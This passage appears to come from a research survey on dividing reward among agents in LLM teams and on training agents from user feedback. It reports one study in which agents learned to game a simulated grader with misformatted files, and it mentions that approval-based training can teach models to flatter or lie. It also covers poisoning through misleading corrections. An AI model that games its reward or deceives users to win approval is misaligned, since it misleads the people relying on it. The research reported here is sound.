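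SHARP measures each worker's contribution by masking that worker alone and recording the change in the final score. The paper calls this a Shapley value, but in the two-agent table above, the same calculation gave 0.6 and 0.8, while the Shapley values were 0.4 and 0.6. SHARP bases the planner's contribution on the average of its workers' positive credits.

With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four question-answering tests, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a method that gives all agents the same reward. The gap was largest on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts (50.8 against 47.0), and close to zero on FRAMES (37.3 against 37.1). Crediting only the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.6, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0, so most of the gain required crediting both.

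Even after training, only 13% of the workers' contributions helped, and 4% did harm. For the remaining 83%, masking the worker did not change whether the answer was right. The worker may have done nothing useful, or another worker may have found the same fact.

### Re-running with a different message

A developer who wants to improve the researcher's notes needs to know which notes work better, not only whether the desk needs a researcher. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, propose C3, which keeps the agent and changes its message:

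1. Keep the record of the run up to the message in question.
2. Have the current model write several alternatives to that message.
3. Let the later agents finish the job several times from each alternative, and average the scores.
4. Subtract the average score of the other alternatives.

Suppose the researcher writes two versions of its note, and the writer produces four replies from each. If three replies from the first note succeed and only one from the second does, the notes' average scores are 0.75 and 0.25, and their credits are +0.5 and −0.5.

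Chen and colleagues criticise removing agents because later agents then receive input they would not normally get. A writer given an empty note may fail only because it has never learned to work without a note. This shifts the credit of every possible note by the same amount, and more re-runs do not reduce the shift. The order of the notes stays correct, but comparisons between agents can be misleading.

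Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the team's score without the Thinker leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, as long as the re-run does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. The criticism therefore does not show that CCPO trains the Thinker in the wrong direction. The subtraction can also reduce noise if that score predicts well how the team would do anyway. The criticism matters more when a developer uses the credits to decide which agent is at fault.

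In the training experiment, one copy of Qwen3-4B wrote a plan for a mathematics problem and another wrote the solution. A program checked the final answer. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, with the same number of scored solutions for each method.

| Source of credit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic (MAPPO) | 69.3% | 3.3% | 92.9% |
| Shared score (MAGRPO) | 74.5% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
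| C3 | 82.8% | 8.0% | 93.4% |

The gain on MATH500 is the clearest advantage over a shared reward in any of these experiments, while GSM8K left little room for improvement. C3 reuses the beginning of each run, so its re-runs did not require more computation. For each problem, it wrote two plans and four solutions to each plan, ten messages in total, whereas eight separate runs take sixteen.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well the critic ranked alternative messages. Its rank correlation with a reference based on 16 new continuations per message was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. C3 reached 0.69 with four continuations, close to the correlation of 0.73 between two such references.

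C3's rankings of opening messages were less reliable in longer chains of agents. When the researchers split the continuations in half and ranked the messages with each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. The main reason was that the alternative opening messages in the ten-agent chain led to almost the same average score, which left little difference to rank them by.

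Re-runs are exact only if the record contains everything that affects the later agents, including tool results, stored memories and routing decisions. A support desk would have to restore the customer's account as it was at the time. If the pending charge has lapsed since then, a re-run on the current account tests a different case from the original.

### Estimating credit from existing scores

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates each agent's contribution from a batch of ordinary runs, each with one team score, without scoring any re-runs. The method sorts every agent's messages into types and gives each type a value so that the values in a run add up as closely as possible to the team's score. At the support desk, notes that mention the lapse date might add 0.3 and curt replies might subtract 0.2.

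An agent's message also affects what later agents do. COSAC therefore lets the current models write continuations and predicts their scores from the fitted values. The credit for agent *k* is

$$A_k=\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

where *R* is the team's reward and *a_k* is the agent's message. In words, the credit is how much the message changed the reward one would expect at that point.

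This approach is weak because it assumes that the agents' contributions add up. That assumption fails when, for example, two agents earn a reward only if their choices match. The value of each choice then depends on the other, so separate values cannot describe the reward. In a game of this type, COSAC learned more slowly than training with a shared reward, but it learned faster once Deshmukh and colleagues added values for pairs of choices.

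Dividing credit helped more in larger simulated teams. The experiments measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward during training. With two agents, the shared reward had slightly lower regret than COSAC (0.116 against 0.125), but with ten agents COSAC had lower regret (0.102 against 0.125). C3 had the highest regret at every team size because all methods were allowed the same number of scores, and C3 used many of them on re-runs.

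Deshmukh and colleagues then trained teams of four small language models with automatic rewards. In one experiment, the agents answered ten science questions from the ARC dataset in turn, each reading the earlier answers. When the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer, the final reward was 0.91 with COSAC and 0.84 with a shared reward. When it depended on each agent's own correctness, the two methods did about equally well, with 0.90 for COSAC and 0.92 for the shared reward.

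In the other experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short programs from the MBPP dataset, and unit tests scored the final program. COSAC learned faster on average than the shared reward, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the difference. The two methods ended with the same score in 22 of 30 paired training runs.

### Marks and blame from a judge

When a run fails, the agents' Shapley values must add up to the team's score of zero. If every smaller group of agents would also have failed, each agent's value is zero and the developer learns nothing about who went wrong.

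In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (November 2025), Yang, Mallick and colleagues therefore propose separate procedures for success and failure. Their proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

After a success, each agent receives its Shapley value, and a judge divides that value among the agent's messages. The judge marks a message +1 if it fits the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it and 0 if it does neither. The reward for message *t* of agent *i* is

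$$r_{i,t}=\phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i}+\lambda\,(s_{i,t}-\bar s_i)\right)$$

where *k_i* is the number of messages the agent wrote, *s* is the mark, *s̄* is the agent's average mark, and λ sets how much the marks matter. Suppose the writer has a Shapley value of 0.6 and wrote three messages with marks of +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.25, the messages earn 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, which again add up to 0.6. If the agent's overall contribution was harmful, its value is negative, and the messages that fit that contribution get the most blame.

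After a failure, a judge looks for the message where the run first went wrong. It checks the record at the halfway point, then keeps halving the part that must contain the error, so a run of 16 messages needs about four checks. The faulty message becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The chosen half can be a correction by a person or a model, or a message from a similar run that succeeded. In the thumbs-down case, the judge might find that the researcher's note was sound and that the first error was the writer's omission of the lapse date.

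Yang and colleagues also want to reward later messages that try to repair the error. But the halving search works reliably only if a run that has gone wrong stays wrong. If the writer corrects the router's mistake and then makes one of its own, the search may find either error.

*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) tested a judge that gives each agent one mark per run, from −1 to +1. The judge compares several runs of the same task in which the agents had different prompts. The method uses the marks to improve the prompts and leaves the models' weights unchanged. Automatic checks scored the runs.

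On GSM8K, this method reached 84.0% accuracy. When every agent received the team's score instead, accuracy was 70.6% after the same number of optimisation steps. But the shared score needs no judge, and using the saved tokens for more steps raised accuracy to 79.6%. These comparisons come from one random seed.

The judge needed several runs to compare. When Zehle reduced each comparison from three runs to two, accuracy fell by 54 points, probably because two runs differ in too many ways to show which agent caused the difference in score. After a live thumbs-down, however, the developer has only one run with a verdict.

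### How the choice of method changes the credit

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared methods of assigning credit but did not train the agents. They used teams of four to six agents, mostly based on GPT-5.4, and scored them automatically on planning in Minecraft, office work, web research and programming.

One experiment compared a judge model's predictions of how a team would do without a given agent or group of agents with the results of running the reduced team. On the Minecraft tasks, the judge was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, most often because it predicted success for a team that failed. The stronger judge, GPT-5.4, agreed less with the real results than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The experiment tested only predictions about removing agents, so it does not show that judges are equally poor at finding a visible error in a record.

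The credit also depended on whether Lu and colleagues removed an agent or replaced its underlying model. In teams with an orchestrator that hands out the work, removing agents concentrated the credit on a few roles, since a team often cannot work at all without its orchestrator. Replacing an agent's model spread the credit more evenly, because the role remained. An agent with high credit under removal therefore does not necessarily have the most to gain from training.

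The same problem appeared when credit was used to choose which agent's prompt to improve. After one agent's prompt had been improved, the success rate was 44.2% if that agent was chosen by the effect of removal and 48.0% if it was chosen by the measured effect of a better prompt. This favours training methods, such as C3, that compare messages the agent might write.

Removing one agent at a time usually ranked agents much as Shapley values did, with average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 across the types of change. It also used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than methods that test many combinations. Agreement was much lower on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role and correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. If either of two identical researcher agents is enough for a score of 1, removing one changes nothing, so this method gives both zero credit, while Shapley values give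 each 0.5.

An agent's credit depends on how success is measured. In a medical team, ranking the agents by their effect on diagnostic accuracy gave nearly the reverse order of ranking them by their effect on answers about medical ethics. A support desk could face a similar conflict between correct answers and satisfied customers. The customer's click measures satisfaction, so using it to assign credit may reward a writer that promises a refund and penalize a researcher that finds the shop does not owe one.

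### Feedback addressed to particular agents

People can make the division easier by saying which agent they mean. M3HF, a 2025 method, collects such comments for teams of agents that play games such as Overcooked. It pauses training several times so that experts and non-experts can watch the agents and comment on their play. A language model works out which agents each comment concerns and uses the comment to fill in a reward template. M3HF then lowers the weight of older comments and of comments that did not improve the team's results. Although the reward comes from people, the agents are game-playing policies rather than language models.

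Another project from 2025 used agent-level feedback to train simulated swarms of unmanned boats. The feedback could concern one boat, how boats behaved towards each other, or the whole team. A language model replaced the human judges and assessed behavior such as whether boats collided or stayed out of certain areas.

Both methods rely on a judge who can see what each agent does. The customer sees only the final reply, but a supervisor who reads the full record could say that the researcher agent was right and the writer agent left something out.

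Feedback on a single agent can also mislead if the judge considers its messages in isolation. This is the core of an argument against using ordinary DPO in collaborative teams. DPO treats the output in a preference pair as the action that earns the reward. In a team, however, an agent often only proposes something, and its collaborators shorten, correct or ignore the proposal before it has any effect. The reward that matters for message *y* is then

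$$\bar r(x,y)=\sum_z P(z\mid x,y)\,r(x,z)$$

where *z* is what the collaborators make of the message. DPO on isolated messages uses *r*(*x*, *y*) instead, so the trained agent takes no account of how its collaborators alter its actions.

Suppose the researcher can write a thorough note that ends with the lapse date or a short one that begins with it. Judges who read only the notes give the thorough one a score of 0.9 and the short one 0.6. But the writer uses only the first few lines, so the final replies score 0.4 with the thorough note and 0.6 with the short one. If both notes were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, DPO trains the researcher to write the thorough note about 20 times as often as the short one. The best policy for the team would write the short note about 7 times as often as the thorough one.

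Labels on the final replies would solve this problem only until the writer learned to read whole notes. Joint training has the advantage that each agent keeps learning from the others' current behaviour.

### The customer never judges the re-runs

Counterfactual methods suit mathematics and programming because a program can score any number of re-runs. But the customer in the refund case judged only one reply before leaving, so if the developer runs the case again without the researcher agent, nobody knows whether the customer would have preferred the new reply.

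A reward model could score the re-run in her place, and some systems do generate and score extra runs. However, the model's score for the original reply may differ from hers. Suppose her thumbs-down counts as 0, while the reward model gives the same reply 0.7 and gives the reply without the researcher 0.5. Subtracting the model's score for the re-run from the customer's verdict gives the researcher a credit of −0.5, but this combines scores from two sources. If the developer uses the model's scores for both replies, the credit is +0.2, but the customer's verdict is ignored. The same difficulty affects Shapley values, which require scores for even more runs that no customer saw.

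Some re-runs are also unsafe on a live system. If the original run issued a refund or changed an account, the developer needs a copy of the system where repeating these actions has no real effect.

The data COSAC needs is closer to what live feedback can provide, because the method uses only verdicts on runs that actually took place. But in the language-model experiments, Deshmukh and colleagues ran each task many times to estimate the value of different messages. A support desk gets one run per customer, and every request is different. COSAC would have to pool similar requests, and its estimates would be poor if the same type of message helps in one case and harms in another.

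A shared reward requires no extra verdicts, which makes it the easiest method to use with live feedback despite its noise. To better separate one agent's effect from the others', the developer can randomly assign customers to different versions of that agent. For example, half of all customers might get a new version of the researcher while the router and the writer stay the same. The difference in approval between the two groups measures the effect of the new researcher, and every verdict comes from a customer who saw the reply. But to reliably detect a small effect, such as a rise in approval from 78% to 80%, the developer would need roughly 6,500 rated runs with each version, and the result would still not show which of the researcher's messages made the difference.

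## Experiments with agents that learn from simulated users' replies

Customers who dislike a reply often say why, for example by writing back "you should have told me when the pending charge will disappear". In several experiments from 2026, agents learned during use from reactions like these, with a language model playing the user. Each experiment adapted a single agent, so the results concern how to turn a reaction into a training signal, not how to divide that signal among several agents.

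### Training a model while it serves users

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and works with files and tools. The system has four processes. One serves the current model, one collects the conversations, one judges earlier responses, and one trains the model. They run at the same time without waiting for each other, so the assistant keeps answering during training. In the tests with simulated users, the trainer updated the model after every 16 training examples and then passed the new weights to the serving process.

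The server answers all requests but trains only on main-line turns, which are the assistant's main responses and its tool calls. It does not train on side turns, which include auxiliary queries and housekeeping such as organising the assistant's memory. The server can judge a response once the next main-line request arrives, because that request contains the user's reply or the result of the tool call. If the user closes the window after the last response, the server has no reply to judge it by.

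### A verdict and a hint from each reply

The judge is a language model that reads a response and whatever came next, then gives a verdict of +1, 0 or −1. The verdict is +1 if the user says thanks or moves on to the next step. It is −1 if the user asks to redo or correct something or repeats the original request, and 0 if the reply is ambiguous. The system can query the judge several times on the same response and take the majority verdict, so votes of −1, −1 and 0 give −1.

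A majority vote cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time, and the judge's instructions make such errors likely. The judge must count every request for a change as negative feedback, and it sees only the response and the reply. If the support desk correctly refuses a refund and the customer asks again, the judge scores the refusal −1 because it cannot check the account or the shop's rules.

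A live conversation gives GRPO no group of responses to compare, so the verdict itself serves as the advantage.

Given a second prompt, the judge decides whether the user's reply contains information that could have improved the response. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. The raw reply would make a worse hint because it may also contain an unrelated question. A teacher model (the policy itself, in the first version of the method) then reads the original conversation with the hint added. It calculates how probable each token of the original response would have been if the user had given the hint at the start. The teacher does not write a new response.

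In its simplest form, the combined signal for token *i* of a response *y* to a conversation *x* is

$$A_i = r + \log \pi_T(y_i \mid x, \text{hint}, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here *r* is the verdict, π_T is the teacher and π_old is the policy that generated the response. As in GRPO, a positive signal makes a token more likely. When the reply contains no correction, only *r* remains in the signal.

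Suppose one model runs the whole support desk and tells the customer, "There was no second charge." She answers, "You should have said when the pending amount will go away." The system then does the following:

1. The server matches her answer to the previous response and sends both to the judge.
2. The judge classifies the answer as a correction and gives a verdict of −1.
3. The judge writes a hint: "Say when a pending authorisation will lapse."
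4. The teacher reads the conversation with this hint and calculates new probabilities for the original response.
5. The trainer adds the verdict to the change in log-probability at each token.

With invented probabilities, two of the tokens might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Log ratio | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" in "no second charge" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
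| End of the response | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −2.10 |

The verdict alone would discourage both tokens equally, even though the statement about the charge was true. With the hint, training discourages stopping too soon about twice as strongly, but it still makes the true statement somewhat less likely.

The revised version of the method also considers tokens that the model did not write. At each position, it compares the policy's four most likely tokens, so if one of them begins the sentence about the lapse date, the method can directly encourage the model to continue with that sentence. It also limits each log ratio to between −1 and 1. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, responses kept getting longer without this limit until half of them exceeded the maximum length, compared with a fifth with it. If the judge writes several hints, the system uses the hint that makes the teacher's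 likely tokens overlap most with the policy's, because training becomes unstable when the teacher differs too much from the policy.

In a multi-agent desk, the customer's replies would give direct feedback only on the writer's messages, but the judge could also score the results of the researcher's tool calls. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of step-by-step judgment on agents working alone, using tasks whose outcomes could be checked automatically. Adding the judgments to the final outcome raised a tool-using agent's score from 0.17 to 0.30 and a graphical-interface agent's score from 0.31 to 0.33.

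### Three simulated users and one model

The main test used homework files based on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. A simulated student asked the assistant for help with the homework, a simulated teaching assistant had it grade the work, and a simulated teacher had it comment on the student's strengths and weaknesses. The teaching assistant wanted detailed and specific comments, and the teacher wanted friendly and patient ones. The student's wishes are less clear, because one description says the student does not want the work to look AI-written, while the published prompt has the student asking for simple explanations that keep all the steps. Each simulated user asked for changes in short, general terms until satisfied with the result.

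Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions the assistant needed before it satisfied each user. When all three users trained the model together, the combined method needed 10.3 sessions on average. GRPO, which here learned from the verdicts alone, needed 14.1, and Mem0, which stores information from earlier conversations instead of changing the weights, needed 14.5. When each user had a separately trained model, the combined method needed 15.0 sessions and Mem0 needed 15.1, so the advantage over memory appeared only in joint training. Joint training may have helped because the model received more feedback in total and the three users wanted similar things, such as fuller and less stiff text. The test did not include users with opposite wishes, such as one who wanted long answers and one who wanted short ones.

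The three roles were trained jointly but did not work as a team. They shared one model, and each dealt with its own user. The teaching assistant's files contained the student's work, and the teacher's files contained the grading. For joint training, however, the researchers prepared these files beforehand, so what the model learned in one role did not change the input to the others.

In an earlier version of the experiment, training on hints improved the assistant much more than training on verdicts. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the language model that played the users also scored how well the assistant's first answers suited them. The untrained model scored 0.17. After 16 updates, it scored 0.23 with verdicts alone, 0.72 with hints alone, and 0.81 with both. Combining them also worked faster than using hints alone, with scores of 0.76 and 0.25 after 8 updates. Hints take longer to accumulate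 because many replies contain no usable correction.

The simulated users had simple preferences about style and length, and success meant matching them. In one example, a simulated teacher had asked for friendliness, and the reply went from just "Correct answer: 189 hours" to five paragraphs of praise, each ending in an emoji, which a real teacher might have found excessive.

Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that learns this way, and that its weights may store private information about the user. Both risks are greater if many customers share one model.

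### One verdict and seven extra runs

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied jobs that take dozens of tool calls and may go wrong in many places. They used a test environment called DEAL, which gives an agent a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks or 2,000 office tasks. In a typical research task, the agent checks a paper's claims against its tables and code and writes the results to a file. The agent attempts each task once. A simulated user, which is a language model with a hidden list of criteria, then responds with one score between 0 and 1 and one written comment.

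Before the simulated user scores the work, a program checks that the required files exist and have a valid format. If they don't, the score is 0. Tan and colleagues added this check because the simulated user could give partial credit to plain text saved under a Word filename. Agents increasingly exploited this during training, which is a case of reward hacking. In one run without the check, the reward collapsed after 40 steps.

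Learning from a single run has a basic limit. If a run scores 0.3, training can make it less likely, but the data contain no example of a better one. If it scores 0.8, the agent cannot tell whether another approach would have earned 1. Tan and colleagues propose a method called Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), in which the agent practises on the same task afterwards:

1. Save a copy of the files before the task starts.
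2. Let the agent do the task once, deliver the result, and collect the user's score and comment.
3. Have a frozen copy of the original model write a list of criteria, based on the task, the delivered work and the user's feedback.
4. Restore the saved files in isolated copies and let the current agent do the task seven more times without seeing the feedback.
5. Have the frozen model score each extra run against the criteria three times, and keep the median.
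6. Update the agent with GRPO, using only the seven extra runs and their self-scores.

The user's verdict therefore influences training only through the criteria. It is the only score from outside the system, but mixing it with the self-scores causes errors. Suppose the user gives the original run 0.6, and the frozen model scores the seven extra runs too high, giving them 0.7 on average when they are really worth 0.5. The mean of all eight scores is then 0.69, so training would discourage the original run even though it was better than the extra runs' true average. If the group contains only self-scores, GRPO cancels any equal overscoring of the seven runs when it subtracts the mean.

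Tan and colleagues checked this on 100 research tasks. The original run was clearly better than the group average in 54 of them, and mixing the scores gave it a negative advantage in 29 of those 54. Since the customer never judges the re-runs, a practical solution is for the developer to use her verdict to decide what to look for, and to have one model score everything that training compares.

### When extra runs help

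With more runs, the best of them tends to be better, but the agent may fail to recognise it. Suppose each self-score equals the true score *R*, plus an offset that is the same for all runs of a task, plus an individual error of at most ε. Tan and colleagues prove that picking the run with the highest self-score out of *K* improves on a single run, on average, by at least

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(R_1,\dots,R_K)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[R_1\right]-2\varepsilon$$

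The factor of 2 is there because the best run may be scored ε too low while another is scored ε too high. If every run is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8, a single run is worth 0.5 on average. All seven runs are worth 0.2 only once in 128 times, so the best of seven is worth 0.795 on average, which is 0.295 more than a single run. With errors of up to 0.1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.295 − 0.2, or 0.095. With errors of up to 0.15, the theorem guarantees no improvement. Extra runs also don't help if the agent produces the same quality every time.

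Tan and colleagues could measure both effects on the 100 research tasks because the simulated user's hidden criteria gave every run a true score. The figures are in points relative to a randomly chosen run, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Extra runs | Gain if one could pick the best | Loss from imperfect self-scores | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| 7 | 30.1 | 9.9 | 20.3 |

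When the frozen model wrote its criteria without the user's feedback, the loss with seven runs rose to 16.0 and the net gain fell to 14.1. In one task, the agent had to check whether a program matched the description in a paper. Without feedback, the criteria rewarded answers that found a match. The user's comment made clear that reporting a mismatch could be correct, and the self-scores then ranked the runs much better.

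The theorem covers choosing one run, whereas SRE trains on all seven. A second result bounds the error in the training gradient, but it leaves out the division by the standard deviation and the clipping used in the actual update. Neither result establishes whether practice on one task helps with the next, which depends on how much the tasks have in common.

### What the feedback contributed

Tan and colleagues trained Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small language model, on each stream, then tested it on 200 new tasks of the same kind and on AARRI-Bench, a separate set of research tasks that a program checks. REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning method, learned only from the original runs and the user's scores. The other two methods keep the weights fixed. CASCADE retrieves earlier successes as examples, and EvoSkill turns feedback into written instructions for later tasks.

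| Method | New research tasks | AARRI-Bench | New office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21.3 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | 26.9 | 30.9 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | 24.9 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| SRE | 41.2 | 38.6 | 46.8 |

SRE came first on all three tests, and a repeat with the research tasks in a different order gave similar results. SRE took 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 18 for REINFORCE++. Giving REINFORCE++ twice as many updates raised its score on new research tasks only to 38.4.

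However, most of SRE's improvement on these tasks did not depend on the user's feedback. SRE scored 37.4 with criteria based only on the task description, so the feedback added about 4 of the 20 points gained. The number of extra runs mattered at least as much. SRE scored 36.5 with five extra runs and 33.9 with three, both below REINFORCE++'s score, which required no extra runs.

The improvement was also much smaller on AARRI-Bench, at about 3 points. Both the tasks and the judging on that benchmark differ from those used in training, whereas on DEAL, the training feedback and the test are based on the same style of written criteria.

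Tan and colleagues also trained a model on the same seven runs using token-level corrections, similar to the hints in OpenClaw-RL but without verdicts. The model scored only 26.1 on new research tasks. Such corrections may work better for teaching preferences about wording than for training agents on long tasks, where the important mistake may be that the agent never opened a relevant file.

### Imperfect feedback

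To test the effect of unreliable users, Tan and colleagues trained agents on 320 research tasks and made some of the comments deliberately misleading. With misleading comments on 80% of tasks, the agent scored 29.0 on new tasks, compared with 29.1 for an agent that received scores but no comments and 28.2 for one trained without any feedback. SRE with accurate feedback had scored 32.6 after 300 tasks. The misleading comments therefore removed most of the benefit of feedback but did not leave the agent worse off than having none.

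The main protection against false comments is that the frozen model reads the task and its files as well as the comment. One false comment called for a report instead of the required spreadsheet file and included an invented figure of 12.5%, but the criteria still specified the spreadsheet file and the figures from the paper. But another comment was an instruction to rank results in reverse order, and one of the criteria included the reversal even though the task defined the correct order.

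A dishonest customer would be a harder test than this one. Only the comments were false, and the scores remained accurate. The comments also contradicted the task or its files, so the frozen model had a chance to detect the falsehoods. A customer who wants an undeserved refund would give a low score along with the false comment, and if the files did not include the shop's refund rules, nothing would contradict the complaint.

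SRE also needs tasks that it can restart. Each DEAL task consists of a request and a folder of files, so copying the folder is enough to restart it. Repeating a support conversation would require someone to play the customer, because the agents could ask a question that the original customer never answered.

### Learning through memory

An agent can also learn from feedback without changing its weights, by storing lessons as text and looking them up later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this with Spark, a memory system made by their employer. They used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. The agent could search about 700 policy documents in every condition.

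Each agent attempted every task four times, each in a new conversation. After each conversation, it received a verdict of correct or incorrect. If it had failed, the feedback could also include the correct sequence of actions. The agent then wrote a lesson in the form "when this happens, do that". If it received only the verdict after a failure, it could record what to avoid but not what to do. The table shows the success rate over all four attempts.

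| Model | No memory | Memory from verdicts | Memory from corrections | Memory built by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts multiplied the success rate by 1.6 and corrections by 2.6. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory, compared with 5 with verdicts alone. However, it was less consistent with corrections, repeating a success on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% with verdicts.

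The agent mostly got better at tasks it had already seen. On first attempts, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without memory. Chance could explain this difference, even though the memory by then held lessons from many other tasks. By the fourth attempt, it solved 23 with corrections. The experiment also used perfectly reliable feedback and ran each condition only once. A support desk that gets the same few problems every day might benefit from this kind of learning, but the experiment does not show that lessons carry over to new problems.

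The agent also has to use what it has stored. In DEAL, Qwen3.5-9B almost never opened the instructions EvoSkill wrote, and its scores were about the same with and without them. The larger GLM-5.2 opened them much more often, and its score rose from 81 to 87. CASCADE sometimes retrieved a case about the right paper but the wrong kind of work. Training the weights avoids these problems because the model has nothing to look up, which may be one reason training worked better for the small models in DEAL.

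*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The model writes lessons from its own records, then trains to respond without the lessons as it would with them. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a model won 7.5% of games without lessons, 18.2% with the lessons in its prompt, and 21.4% after training. In another game, Frozen Lake, a smaller model won 7.3% without lessons, 23.8% with them, and 31.1% after training. Adding more lessons to the prompt eventually stopped helping, but a new round of training and play brought further improvement. The feedback came from the games' descriptions of each move, not from real or simulated users.

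In Frozen Lake, the model scored 22.7% after training with lessons from a larger model's games, less than with lessons from its own games. Mistral Large, by contrast, gained more from Claude Sonnet 5's memory than from its own. One possible reason is that this memory held lessons about the bank's rules, which are the same for every model, while a game strategy may be too difficult for a smaller model to follow.

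When agents learn from live feedback by storing lessons in memory, a developer can read a bad lesson and delete it. Removing the effect of one false verdict from a model's weights is much harder. Several agents can also share a memory, though someone still has to work out whether a complaint about a reply should become a lesson for the writer agent or the researcher agent.

### How simulated users differ from people

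Simulated users allow experiments that no developer could run on customers. Researchers can give every method the same tasks, choose how many comments are false, and score runs that a real user would never see. OpenClaw-RL and DEAL used these advantages to show that a model can learn a consistent preference or standard from limited feedback. They do not establish whether real users give such consistent feedback, and direct comparisons suggest that simulated users are too easy to deal with.

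In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The largest differences were in communication style. Simulators were more polite and more alike than people, and they gave all their information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people.

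The simulators' ratings were also too favourable. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale, and how human it seemed by 55%. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and four models trained specifically to imitate users did worse than the best general ones. People's ratings were also only weakly related to the results of τ-bench's automatic database check. An agent that learns from that check, as in the banking experiment, may therefore get better at the tasks without pleasing customers more.

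In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. They also compared the simulators with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so agents trained on simulated replies might serve these customers less well.

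Both studies tested finished agents without training any, so they do not measure how much a simulator's faults affect learning. The effect could go in either direction. Real users who push back would give OpenClaw-RL's judge more complaints to learn from, but in more varied and less orderly language. The people in these studies were also playing assigned roles with no money at stake, so they had less reason than a customer to give up or to press for something they were not owed.

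The simulated teacher in OpenClaw-RL always asked for a rewrite when the comments were not friendly enough. A real teacher might correct them by hand, or thank the assistant out of politeness and never use it again. Single models have been trained on feedback from real work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers finally kept, and the share of suggestions they accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Those developers were fixing code they needed anyway, so unlike a simulated user, they had a reason to get it right.

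## Experiments on polite, uninformed and manipulable users

Customers sometimes thank a support desk that has failed them. Suppose the desk cannot find a customer's refund, and she writes, "Thanks so much for trying, I'll ask my bank." She knows she has no refund, so a careful reader could tell that she is only being polite. Another customer writes, "Perfect, thank you" after the desk tells him his refund is on its way, although the refund tool returned an error. He means what he writes but has been misinformed, and a reader could not tell that from his message alone. Counting either message as approval would reward the desk for a failure.

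Experiments from 2026 tested both faults in a model that learns from users' reactions. Other experiments show that a model trained on approval can learn to flatter or lie to get it. All of these experiments used single models, almost always trained with simulated users.

### A small model that trains every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulated deployments of small language models, some lasting a year. Most used Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone. Each deployment repeated the same daily cycle:

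1. The model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts were good enough to serve as lessons.
3. At night, the model trains to imitate the new lessons and some recent older ones.
4. The updated model starts work the next morning.

In the main experiments, the model shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely its purchases matched the requests, averaged over 50 separate test tasks. The untrained model scored about 13, mostly because it ran out of steps before buying anything.

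Kongsilp compared five judges. The table shows their average scores after 14 days. Each judge had five deployments, but one self-judged deployment crashed. The separate reader's result comes from a second experiment with the same kind of user.

| Judge | What it uses | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
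| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Separate reader, first version | The request and the user's reaction | 39.7 |
| No training | Nothing | 14.2 |

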